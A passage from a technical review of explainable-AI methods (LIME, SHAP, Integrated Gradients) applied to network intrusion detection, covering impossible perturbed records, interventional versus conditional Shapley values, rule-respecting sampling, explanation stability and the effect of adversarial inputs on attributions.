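Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found that adding Gaussian noise to five numerical features of US census records made 73% of the copies impossible, mostly by making capital gains or losses negative. If a person has neither, the noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of copies. Network flow records can also contain many zeros. If ten such features are zero, only about one copy in a thousand would have no negative value among them.

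Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, also breaking a rule in 73% of copies. Correlations describe how features tend to vary together but don't exclude any values.

The rate of impossible copies depends heavily on the features. On six census features, excluding gains and losses, LIME's own sampler broke a physical rule in 0.21% of copies, but an anomaly detector flagged 36% of the copies as unusual, compared with 10% of real records. Burger had switched off LIME's quartile ranges. With the default ranges, LIME can't draw a negative packet count unless the training data contains one, but it can still combine values that never occur together.

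*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) checked SHAP against rules extracted from databases, such as the rule that each age belongs to only one life stage. On average, between 64% and 74% of the feature subsets that standard estimators evaluated broke at least one rule.

### Two models that agree on every real flow

A small example shows why this matters. Two intrusion detectors use only the protocol and whether a certain TCP flag is set:

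| Flow | Can it occur? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, flag set | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TCP, flag not set | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| UDP, flag not set | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| UDP, flag set | No | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Model A uses only the flag, while model B also requires the protocol to be TCP. They give the same output for every real flow. Suppose SHAP explains the first flow, using one flow of each possible kind as background data. When it keeps only the flag, it takes the protocol from each background flow. One of these is UDP, which produces an impossible input, a UDP flow with the flag. The average output is then 0.90 for model A and 0.63 for model B, while all the other averages are the same for both models. As a result, model A's attributions are 0.00 for the protocol and 0.53 for the flag, while model B's are 0.13 and 0.40.

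Slack and colleagues rigged classifiers to exploit this gap. Lee and colleagues measured its effect with a model that depended only on whether a person was over 50, except when the combination of age and life stage was impossible. In those cases, they added an arbitrary amount to the output. As they increased this amount, KernelSHAP more often ranked life stage above age, although no prediction for a real person had changed. Nearly a third of KernelSHAP's feature subsets broke the rule linking age and life stage. Their own method, RelShap, follows rules extracted from the data, so when it keeps an age of 35, it fills in "middle" as the life stage. It ranked age first every time. However, it relies on the extracted rules being correct, and a pattern that holds by chance in a small dataset could become a false rule.

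### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

As described earlier, SHAP can ignore the explained record when it fills in absent features (the interventional version) or draw only values that fit it (the conditional version):

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathrm{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathrm{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

In the two-model example, every real flow with the flag set uses TCP, so the conditional version never submits the impossible flow. If the three possible flows are equally common, it gives both models the same attributions, 0.07 for protocol and 0.47 for the flag. But model A ignores the protocol, so its 0.07 comes from the correlation between protocol and flag in the data.

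Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a decisive flaw that conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the model ignores. In their example, a model returns its first feature and ignores the second, but the two are always equal in the data, so conditional Shapley values split the credit evenly between them. Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and leave the others as they would have been, as interventional Shapley values do.

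In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for the conditional version. They define the contribution of a set of features as the output we should expect when we know only those features. If we know that a patient's systolic pressure is 95, we also know that the diastolic pressure is not 110. KernelSHAP ignores such knowledge, so it can give badly wrong explanations when features are strongly dependent. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) add that explanations based on unrealistic records can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive features.

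Both sides ran experiments, but these can't settle the dispute because each side measured error against the quantity it prefers. Aas and colleagues used conditional values, and Janzing and colleagues used the interventional values of a linear model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference. Conditional values also gave credit to body mass index, which is correlated with some of these features but was not used by the model. That could help a researcher studying mortality or an auditor looking for indirect discrimination, but it would mislead a developer checking the model. In a test on loans, changing the features that interventional values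 ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that conditional values ranked highest. In a simulated search for genes that affect a drug response, conditional values found more of the right genes.

The interventional version tests the model on impossible records, which can help an operator who suspects that someone has altered the model. Malware that writes numbers directly into a classifier's input can enter values that no network or heart could produce, so the model's behavior on such records can matter for security. However, the attributions can change even when the model's outputs for real records stay the same.

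Conditional values are also hard to estimate. With ten features, the calculation needs a separate conditional distribution for each of 1,022 subsets. Aas and colleagues either assume that the data's distribution has a standard shape or average over training records that resemble the one being explained. The second approach works well only when few features are fixed, because fixing more leaves too few similar training records. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two software packages provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importance scores, so users can't easily judge the estimation error.

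*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes keeping the interventional definition but restricting it to realistic records. In the test by Lee and colleagues, this reduced rule violations to 5.1%, close to the conditional version's 4.8%. Both methods estimate which records are realistic, so some impossible ones get through.

Users may not notice the problem. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each absent feature separately, which creates even more impossible records than the usual interventional version.

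### Rules for a valid flow

El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't estimate which flows are likely but write down rules for which ones are allowed. The rule-valid set contains every record that satisfies all the rules in a list $\mathcal R$:

$$\mathcal V_{\mathcal R}=\{x : r(x)=1 \text{ for every } r\in\mathcal R\}$$

where $r(x)$ is 1 if record $x$ obeys rule $r$. There are four kinds of rule:

| Kind | Example |
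|---|---|
| Domain | Durations and packet counts are not negative |
| Order | The maximum packet length is at least the mean, and the mean at least the minimum |
| Protocol gate | A flow that does not use TCP has zeros in all TCP-only fields |
| Derived field | The range of packet lengths equals the maximum minus the minimum |

Similar rules could cover a ward record, such as that diastolic pressure can't exceed systolic. But a record can follow every rule and still be unrealistic. The impossible login from the first section, with fewer than 16 bytes per packet, would pass unless someone had written a rule about packet size.

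Under the audit's theorem, if two models give the same answers on the rule-valid set, and an explanation method submits only records from that set, the method must explain both models identically. When the method runs on both models with the same record and random seed, its first query is the same, so the answers are the same. Each later query depends only on the record, the seed and the earlier answers, so it is also the same, and so are the final attributions. Conversely, if the answer to even one invalid query can affect the attributions, two sets of answers can agree on all valid queries and still lead to different explanations, as with models A and B.

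A model's "answers" include everything the explanation method obtains from it, including gradients if the method uses them. Two models can give the same outputs on every valid record and still have different gradients there, so a gradient method can explain them differently. For example, if all valid records have $v=0$, the functions $f(u,v)=0$ and $g(u,v)=v$ agree on all of them, but their gradients with respect to $v$ are 0 and 1.

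El-Mahmoud and colleagues also prove that when two models agree on all valid queries, the probability that their explanations differ is at most the probability that a run includes an invalid query. This bound is of little use for ordinary LIME, because even at Burger's low rate of 0.21%, a run with 5,000 copies would almost certainly include an invalid query.

The theorem also doesn't show that an explanation is correct. A method that gave every feature the same attribution would satisfy it perfectly.

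### Repairing the queries

The rule-respecting version of LIME changes how the method makes its copies:

1. It draws a protocol according to how often each one occurs in the training data.
2. It draws each categorical feature from training records with that protocol, and adds random noise to the numerical features.
3. It repairs the copy in a fixed order. It corrects forbidden values, restores the order of minimum, mean and maximum, limits the standard deviation to the range, sets fields that don't apply to the protocol to zero, and recomputes derived fields.
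4. It submits the repaired copy to the model and fits the same kind of surrogate as before.

For KernelSHAP, the audit uses only benign flows as background data. It combines the explained flow with each background flow as usual, then repairs the mixture before submitting it. The weights and regression stay the same.

A repair can undo the change that SHAP is supposed to test. In the two-model example, repairing the UDP flow that has the flag set removes the flag. With the same three background flows, SHAP assigns 0.13 to protocol and 0.40 to the flag for both models. The explanations now agree, as the theorem requires, but model A's explanation again credits a feature that the model does not use.

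The audit only partly controls the tree and gradient versions. TreeSHAP and DeepExplainer receive the benign background data, but the audit doesn't repair the mixtures they use internally. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the audit replaces an all-zero reference record with a training record close to the decision threshold. Integrated Gradients also switches categorical features directly from one valid value to another, with no fractional values in between. These changes don't guarantee that every step stays within the rules.

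### Results on four datasets

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard and rule-respecting explanations on four public intrusion datasets with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. They measured repeatability by Jaccard overlap, the number of features that two runs' top-k lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list. Their version of faithfulness correlation replaced top-ranked features with their averages. LIME's results were:

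| Model and dataset | Repeatability, standard | Repeatability, with rules | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, NSL-KDD | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Neural network, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Neural network, UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Neural network, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.30 |
| Random forest, NSL-KDD | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
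| Random forest, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Random forest, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost, NSL-KDD | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| XGBoost, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| XGBoost, UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

The audit emphasizes the six settings where standard LIME repeated perfectly, scoring 1.00, and the rule-respecting version averaged only 0.575. The rule-respecting version was more repeatable in all six of the other settings, averaging 0.58 against 0.31. Standard LIME scored 1.00 for all three models on two datasets and for none on the other two, so the perfect scores probably come from the data or the test setup, not from the models. Repeated runs with the same seed would also give 1.00, and the audit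 does not report its seeds.

The five changes of sign mentioned in the previous section include all four comparisons with neural networks. LIME's average for neural networks fell from 0.28 to −0.07, so larger attributions went with slightly smaller falls in the score. Its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for random forests and fell from 0.23 to 0.18 for XGBoost. SHAP's average barely changed for neural networks (0.63 to 0.62) or random forests (0.79 to 0.80), but rose from 0.58 to 0.71 for XGBoost. On neural networks, Integrated Gradients fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and DeepLIFT rose from 0.51 to 0.54, which reversed their order.

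The rules may not have made LIME worse, despite the negative average. Replacing features with averages during the test can itself create invalid flows, and the audit did not measure how often this happened. An explanation fitted to valid flows may therefore score poorly because it doesn't predict the model's behavior on invalid ones.

The audit also cannot show that invalid flows caused the differences, because it changed LIME's sampling and added the repairs at the same time. Burger's results suggest that changing the sampling alone can change LIME's explanations. Shuffling the values of each feature among similar real records broke no physical rules, but LIME's top feature changed in 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to test the old sampling with repairs and the new sampling without them.

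Rankings from different models and explanation methods also agreed more in the rule-respecting versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 instead of 0.22. Some of this increase resulted from the design, since the reference records for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were chosen by the same rule.

In a test of feature selection, the rule-respecting SHAP ranking for the neural network removed 85% of the features and lowered the median F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of retrained models by 0.68 percentage points. Standard SHAP removed slightly more features but lowered the score by 1.88 points. Rule-respecting LIME removed 84% and lowered it by 4.27 points, while standard LIME removed 59% and lowered it by 1.15.

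### Attacked records and running times

The audit also tested the neural networks against FGSM and PGD attacks, then repaired the attacked records. At an attack size of 0.1, repair reduced FGSM's success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% and PGD's from 74.6% to 58.8%. The attacks did not account for the repair, so an attacker who searched only among valid flows might do better.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues then compared attributions before the attack with those after FGSM and repair. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of attributions have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over attack sizes from 0.01 to 0.3, the results were:

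| Method | Standard | Rule-respecting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | −0.023 | 0.452 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.212 | 0.413 |
| SHAP | 0.221 | 0.123 |
| LIME | 0.153 | 0.132 |

DeepLIFT improved most, although its only change was a new reference record. LIME became slightly less stable with repaired queries. The results therefore don't show that valid queries make explanations more stable under attack.

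Rule-respecting LIME was better at identifying the features that the attack had changed. Its top-ranked feature was a changed one 15.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% for standard LIME, and the changed features' average rank was 41 instead of 73. However, FGSM moves almost every feature, so this result depends on which ones count as changed.

The rule-respecting methods were also much slower. The average times per explanation, in milliseconds, were:

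| Model and method | Standard | Rule-respecting |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 92.2 | 1,690.6 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 65.1 | 828.8 |
| Neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 54.6 |
| Neural network, DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Random forest, LIME | 127.3 | 1,738.0 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 13.9 | 248.5 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 123.4 | 1,737.4 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.10 | 1,990.7 |

SHAP took about 20,000 times as long on XGBoost, which suggests that the two versions used different algorithms. At 1.7 seconds each, explaining the 10,940 alarms from the earlier example of a million flows one after another would take about five hours. A monitor that checks every prediction would have to explain all million flows, which would take about 20 days.

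## Stability: does the explanation repeat?

An explanation can change without an attack. LIME may explain the same record differently when run with a different random seed. A slight change in the record, such as one more heartbeat per minute, may alter the attributions but not the prediction. Retraining the model or choosing new background data may also change the explanation of an unchanged record. Researchers use "stability" to cover all three cases, although a method can be stable in one and unstable in another. TreeSHAP, for example, gives identical values when it explains the same record twice, but those values can change after retraining.

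### Measuring the change

Suppose LIME explains the remote login from the first section twice, with different seeds, and ranks its ten features as follows (the ranks are invented):

| Feature | Rank in run 1 | Rank in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination port | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | 2 | 3 |
| Incoming bytes | 3 | 2 |
| TCP flags | 4 | 6 |
| Outgoing packets | 5 | 7 |
| Protocol | 6 | 4 |
| Incoming packets | 7 | 5 |
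| Outgoing bytes | 8 | 8 |
| Application | 9 | 10 |
| Source port | 10 | 9 |

Both top-five lists contain the destination port, the duration and the incoming bytes, so the top-5 overlap is 3/5, or 0.60. Two random rankings of ten features would have an average overlap of 0.50. Many studies instead report Jaccard overlap, which is lower for the same two lists (3/7, or 0.43) because it divides by the seven features that appear in at least one list.

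Rank correlation uses the whole ranking. Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. The squared differences add up to 20, so $\rho = 1-120/990 = 0.88$. This is high because no feature moved more than two places. The overlap is lower because four features crossed the line between fifth and sixth place.

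A third measure compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input. It takes the largest ratio among nearby records $x'$ that have the same prediction as $x$:

$$R(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

The features need a common scale first, or a difference of 100 bytes would count for more than a difference of ten breaths per minute.

LIME's default settings do badly on this measure because the explanation can jump when a value crosses from one range into the next. Suppose the attribution for respiratory rate jumps by 0.20 at 21 breaths per minute. The ratio of that jump to the difference in respiratory rate is 1 for patients at 20.9 and 21.1, is 10 for patients at 20.99 and 21.01, and grows without limit as the two rates get closer. Within a range, the ratio would be zero without random variation, but even a small random difference becomes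 large when divided by a tiny distance. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the jumps between ranges could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported in 2018.

### Why LIME varies and TreeSHAP does not

LIME's random variation comes from the averages behind its surrogate. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, write the surrogate's coefficients as

$$\hat\beta=\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Gamma,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1n Z^\top\Pi Z,\qquad \hat\Gamma=\frac1n Z^\top\Pi f$$

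Each row of $Z$ lists one copy's switches, $\Pi$ holds the copies' weights, and $f$ holds the classifier's outputs. Both $\hat\Sigma$ and $\hat\Gamma$ are averages over $n$ random copies, so a new seed changes them slightly, which also changes the coefficients. For a linear model and a simplified version of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with high probability, the error in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. In 20 runs on a linear model of house prices with 13 features, the coefficients clustered around their predicted values with only 1,000 copies per run.

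Guarantees are much weaker if the model need not be linear. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of copies that is enough for LIME to settle, but that number includes the factor $2^{4d}$ for $d$ features, which is about a trillion for ten features. LIME may settle with far fewer copies in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that the usual 5,000 are enough.

Small errors can also reorder the features. Suppose the classifier's outputs on the copies have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the surrogate accounts for 20% of their variation. If all 5,000 copies count equally and each switch is on in a quarter of them, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.009. In about one run in three, a feature whose coefficient would be 0.030 with unlimited copies then ranks below one whose coefficient would be 0.025. With 20,000 copies, this still happens in about one run in five. The variation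 that the surrogate misses acts as noise, so a poor fit makes LIME less repeatable.

TreeSHAP has no such noise because it draws no random copies. KernelSHAP and GradientExplainer can vary between seeds, as LIME does.

### Repeatable and wrong

Fixing LIME's random seed makes its errors repeat too, and using more perturbed copies doesn't correct errors caused by the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the model $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, which uses only the first two of its ten input features. With 10,000 copies and a kernel width of 1, LIME gave those two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 and the others about zero. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, although the model relies on it as much as on the first.

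In the default software, changing the kernel width can't erase a linear model's feature in this way, but changing the number of ranges can. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME multiplies $\lambda$, the model's weight for a feature, by the feature's average value in the record's range minus its average across the other ranges. Take a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four ranges, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so a record in the third range gets a coefficient of $3.33\lambda$. With five ranges, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, so a record in the middle range gets a coefficient of zero, however large $\lambda$ is. In an experiment with ten such features and 100 runs per setting, changing from four to five ranges moved every coefficient close to zero. Checking only whether these runs agreed would not have revealed the problem.

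### LIME on Internet of Things traffic

In *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks*, Alqahtani, Alakeel and Abuhaimed (2026) measured repeatability, fidelity and usefulness. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked physical devices, such as sensors and home appliances. Their detector averages the probabilities from a group of decision trees and from LightGBM, a program for boosted trees. They ran LIME ten times on each of 200 test records and compared the top seven features of every pair of runs. They also compared how far the predicted probability fell when they replaced the top features with their medians and when they replaced random features.

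| Dataset (number of features) | Top-7 Jaccard between runs | Surrogate's R² | Fall, top features replaced | Fall, random features replaced | Top 15 features shared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIoT2023 (46) | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 9 |
| TON_IoT (124) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 3 |
| Edge-IIoTset (59) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 7 |

The last column gives the study's Jaccard figures as counts of shared features. On TON_IoT, two runs shared only two or three of their top seven features on average. Random lists would share fewer than one, so LIME's selections were not purely random, but an analyst who ran it again would have seen a mostly different list. Alqahtani and colleagues warn against treating a single LIME output as the explanation of a prediction, although they later call LIME's explanations "reasonably stable".

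They also call fidelity consistently high, because replacing the top features lowered the probability about five to seven times as much as replacing random ones. But LIME's surrogate model accounted for at most 21% of the variation in the detector's outputs. LIME apparently found features that mattered but described their effects poorly. Random features are also easy to beat on TON_IoT, because the detector can do without most of its 124 features.

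LIME's agreement with SHAP is hard to interpret. On TON_IoT, the two methods shared three of their top 15 features, and chance alone would give about two. But the SHAP ranking was global and described only the LightGBM part of the detector, while LIME explained the whole detector.

To test whether the attributions were useful, Alqahtani and colleagues retrained the detector on the 15 features with the highest attributions. It kept 98.4% to 99.4% of its F1 score (averaged over the classes), and predictions took 8% to 38% less time. On TON_IoT, the model shrank from 148 to 40 megabytes. This is a real benefit, but it provides little evidence about explanations of single alerts, because averaging attributions over many records removes much of the random variation. Alqahtani and colleagues also compared the smaller detector only with the full one, so a simpler way of choosing 15 features might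 have worked as well.

### Small changes to a flow

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) tested whether TreeSHAP's explanations change when a flow changes slightly. Tolay again used data from CICIoT2023, after removing exact duplicates, which made up 55% of the valid rows. For each of 50 benign and 50 attack records, Tolay made ten copies and added noise to nine continuous features, such as the traffic rate. The noise was scaled to 1% of each feature's interquartile range. A copy counted only if the model gave it the same label as the original and its attack probability moved by at most 0.05, with at most five copies counted per record.

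| Model | Top-5 Jaccard | Rank correlation | Relative change in attributions, benign | Relative change in attributions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.866 | 0.981 | 0.046 | 0.279 |
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.985 | 0.048 | 0.144 |
| XGBoost | 0.783 | 0.961 | 0.135 | 0.242 |

The median Jaccard overlap between XGBoost's top-five feature lists was 0.67 (4/6), so in a typical comparison, noise that hardly affected the prediction replaced one of the five features. Doubling the noise lowered XGBoost's average overlap from 0.783 to 0.749. XGBoost may look less stable than the other two models partly because only its attributions were in log-odds.

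The decision tree's attributions changed six times as much for attacks as for benign traffic. A small change in a feature's value can move it across a split and send the record to a different leaf, even if both leaves give nearly the same probability. In a forest, such a shift in one tree has less effect because there are 149 others.

Some of these copies may have been impossible flows, because the noise changed the minimum, average and maximum separately and no rule kept them in order. Tolay acknowledges that the test doesn't generate complete, realistic traffic.

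### What the explanations cost

Tolay also timed TreeSHAP on an ordinary computer. For 5,000 records, the results were:

| Model | Time to predict (seconds) | Time to explain (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.0004 | 5.6 | 13,026 |
| Random forest | 0.025 | 700.8 | 28,217 |
| XGBoost | 0.004 | 1.5 | 358 |

The forest was slow partly because its 150 trees were up to 20 splits deep, while XGBoost's 300 trees were at most eight splits deep. The software probably matters too, since one decision tree took almost four times as long to explain as 300 boosted trees. At these speeds, explaining all 3.09 million test records would take about 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost. The forest had the most stable explanations and the fewest false alarms, but an operator who prefers it for those reasons would have to wait much longer for the explanations.

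Operators can save time by explaining fewer predictions. Explaining only alarms cuts the work by about 51% on a test set with equal numbers of benign and attack records. But this policy never explains missed attacks, because they raise no alarm. Tolay therefore also explained records that the model called benign if their attack probability exceeded a low threshold. For XGBoost, a threshold of 0.0065 covered about 95% of missed attacks and saved 23% of the work.

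On the original test set, where 95% of the records were attacks, the same policy saved only 2.6%. Both results imply that the policy explained about 53% of benign records. On a network where almost all traffic is benign, it would save nearly half the work, if that traffic resembled the test data.

### After retraining or a change of background

Neither IoT study compared explanations of the same record before and after routine retraining, but one of Tolay's experiments shows why they could differ. A feature called Number, whose median was 10 in benign records and 100 in attacks, dominated XGBoost's built-in importance ranking. Retraining without Number lowered the F1 score by only 0.00002, although explanations of the new model could no longer give Number any credit. Ordinary retraining keeps every feature, but it could still shift credit between features that carry similar information.

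If two models give nearly the same outputs, there is a limit to how much LIME's explanations can differ. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, apart from sampling error and regularization,

$$\lVert\beta^f-\beta^g\rVert\le\frac{\sqrt{d(9d+4p^2)}\;e^{1/(2\nu^2)}}{p-1}\;\max_x|f(x)-g(x)|$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the models, $d$ is the number of features, $p$ is the number of ranges and $\nu$ is the kernel width. With ten features and the default settings, the factor in front of the maximum is about 14. If the outputs never differ by more than 0.01, the coefficients taken together can differ by at most 0.14. That is a worst case, but it is large enough to remove a feature with a coefficient of 0.10. The maximum also covers impossible records, on which two models may disagree widely even if they agree on all real ones.

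Interventional SHAP has a tighter limit if the background data stays the same. If no output on the mixed records changes by more than 0.01, then no $v(S)$ does either. Each attribution is an average of differences between two such values, so it changes by at most 0.02.

Even a new background sample from the same ward can change SHAP's values. The earlier linear alarm adds 0.01 for each extra heartbeat per minute. If heart rates on the ward have a standard deviation of 20 beats per minute, the average heart rate of 100 randomly chosen patients has a standard error of 2. The heart-rate attribution of 0.32 therefore has a standard error of 0.02, although TreeSHAP's calculation contains no randomness. Keeping the same background sample removes this variation, but the attributions still depend on which patients it contains.

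### Attempts to repair LIME

*DLIME* (2019), designed for computer-aided diagnosis, removes the random copies. It groups the training records into clusters, finds the cluster most common among the patient's nearest neighbors, and fits a linear regression to the records in that cluster. The explanation repeats exactly, and because the records belong to real patients, DLIME avoids many of the impossible combinations that LIME creates. However, a cluster may contain few records or extend far from the patient, which can make the fit worse. If the regression doesn't weight records by their distance from the patient, everyone in the same cluster gets the same coefficients. A different number of clusters or new training data can still change the explanation.

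Other versions of LIME keep the random copies but control the variation. *S-LIME* (2021) uses statistical tests to decide whether it needs more copies before it chooses a feature. In a test with 20 repetitions on a forest of 500 trees, it gave more consistent feature lists than LIME. However, S-LIME makes extra queries to the model, and the surrogate can still be a poor fit.

B-LIME, by Abdullah and colleagues, adapts LIME to electrocardiograms by resampling the signal in a way that accounts for the order of the measurements, which ordinary LIME ignores.

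Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a decision tree or a random forest in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*. They tested four classifiers on CIC-IDS-2018, a public intrusion dataset they reduced to 32 features. For each combination of settings, they ran LIME 30 times with 5,000 copies and compared the top ten features. They also tried five distributions for generating the copies.

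Decision-tree surrogates had an R² close to 1 for all four classifiers under three of the distributions. The linear surrogate's R² fell as low as 0.047, for XGBoost with normally distributed noise. The Jaccard overlap between runs was 0.99 for the best tree surrogate but only 0.71 for another, so the choice of distribution mattered too.

The near-perfect R² may be misleading, because a deep regression tree can memorize the copies it was trained on and the paper doesn't report a test on separate copies. The experiment also covered only three records, each from a different class, which is too few to show how the method performs on ordinary traffic. Tree surrogates also lose some of LIME's simplicity. A linear coefficient shows whether a feature raised or lowered the score, while a tree's usual importance values show only how much the tree used that feature. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene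 acknowledge that forest surrogates may be harder to interpret.

### Measuring ordinary variation first

A monitor that compares explanations needs a record of how much they vary when there is no attack. On TON_IoT, two LIME runs on the same record and model had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.21, so an alarm set to trigger whenever the overlap fell below 0.5 would go off constantly. The operator could instead measure the overlap on ordinary records and set the threshold so that only 1% fall below it, but that would still cause many false alarms on a busy network.

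The threshold also has to account for the type of traffic. In Tolay's decision tree, attributions were much less stable for attacks than for benign flows. A threshold based mostly on benign flows could therefore trigger false alarms that someone had altered the model.

To check the model itself, the operator can keep a fixed set of reference records and explain them with the same seed, settings and background data each time. LIME then submits the same perturbed copies to the old and new versions of the model, so any difference in the attributions comes from the model. Routine retraining could still be the cause. To learn how large a difference retraining usually makes, the operator would have to retrain the model several times on data known to be clean and explain the reference records each time.

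## How adversarial inputs change explanations

LIME and SHAP compute attributions from the values in a record, so an attacker who alters those values can change the explanation without touching the model. The explanation and the prediction may not change together. An attack can flip the label but leave the top features mostly the same. In network traffic, a few extra packets can also change the main reason the explanation gives for an alarm, even though the classifier still raises it.

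### Why attributions depend on the input's position

SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. If the model and background data stay the same, the baseline does too, so for a record $x$ and its altered version $x'$:

$$\sum_i\big[\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)\big]=f(x')-f(x)$$

An attack that lowers a detector's score from 0.90 to 0.20 must also lower the sum of the attributions by 0.70. If a flow scores 0.51, lowering its score by 0.02 is enough to bring it below a threshold of 0.5. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it may shift the explanation less than an attack that keeps pushing the score down.

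In a linear model, each attribution changes by the feature's weight times the change in the feature's value. FGSM moves every feature by the same amount, so the features with the largest weights also have the largest attribution changes. Rajhans and Khawarey found a similar pattern in a neural network that detects phishing addresses in their earlier *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026). Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic above, though they took it as a sign that robustness and interpretability fail together.

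Trees add sudden jumps. Suppose a detector first checks whether a flow has more than 30 incoming packets. If not, it looks at the duration and returns 0.80 for anything over 2,000 milliseconds and 0.10 otherwise. If so, it looks at the incoming bytes instead and returns 0.80 for anything over 3,000 and 0.10 otherwise. The remote login from the first section has 23 incoming packets, 3,164 bytes and a duration of 2,310 milliseconds. An attacker adds ten packets of 40 bytes each. With a single background flow of 10 packets, 500 bytes and 500 milliseconds, SHAP gives:

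| Flow | Score | Packets | Bytes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original login | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Login with ten extra packets | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The attack leaves the score unchanged but moves half the credit from duration to bytes. This can happen because SHAP also uses the model's scores for inputs that mix the record with the background flow. The input with the login's packets and duration but the background flow's bytes scores 0.80 before the attack and 0.10 after it.

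The packet count has an attribution of zero both times, even though changing it sent the flow down the other branch. The extra packets raise the score in some of SHAP's mixtures and lower it in others, and the two effects cancel. An analyst who looked for the altered feature at the top of the list would miss it.

This can happen in neural networks even without a split. Sarpong and Commey review work that found that small changes to an input can greatly change a network's gradient-based attributions while barely changing its prediction. A gradient measures slope, and a function can have steep slopes even when its value changes little. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Averaging gradients over many points, as SHAP's GradientExplainer does, reduces the problem.

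With LIME's default settings, an attack that moves no feature out of its quartile range leaves the explanation unchanged apart from random variation, even if it flips the predicted label.

### Phishing addresses and network traffic

Rajhans and Khawarey measured attribution changes in random forests and XGBoost models on four datasets. These cover phishing web addresses, two collections of ordinary network flows (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT) and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). Their Robustness Index (RI) is a model's average accuracy over attack sizes from zero to a maximum:

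$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The maximum was 0.30 standard deviations per feature. A model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 0.98 to 0.38 has an RI of 0.68.

For explanations, they average the absolute change in attribution over the test records and the $d$ features. The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) then summarizes how this average, $\bar D$, grows with the attack:

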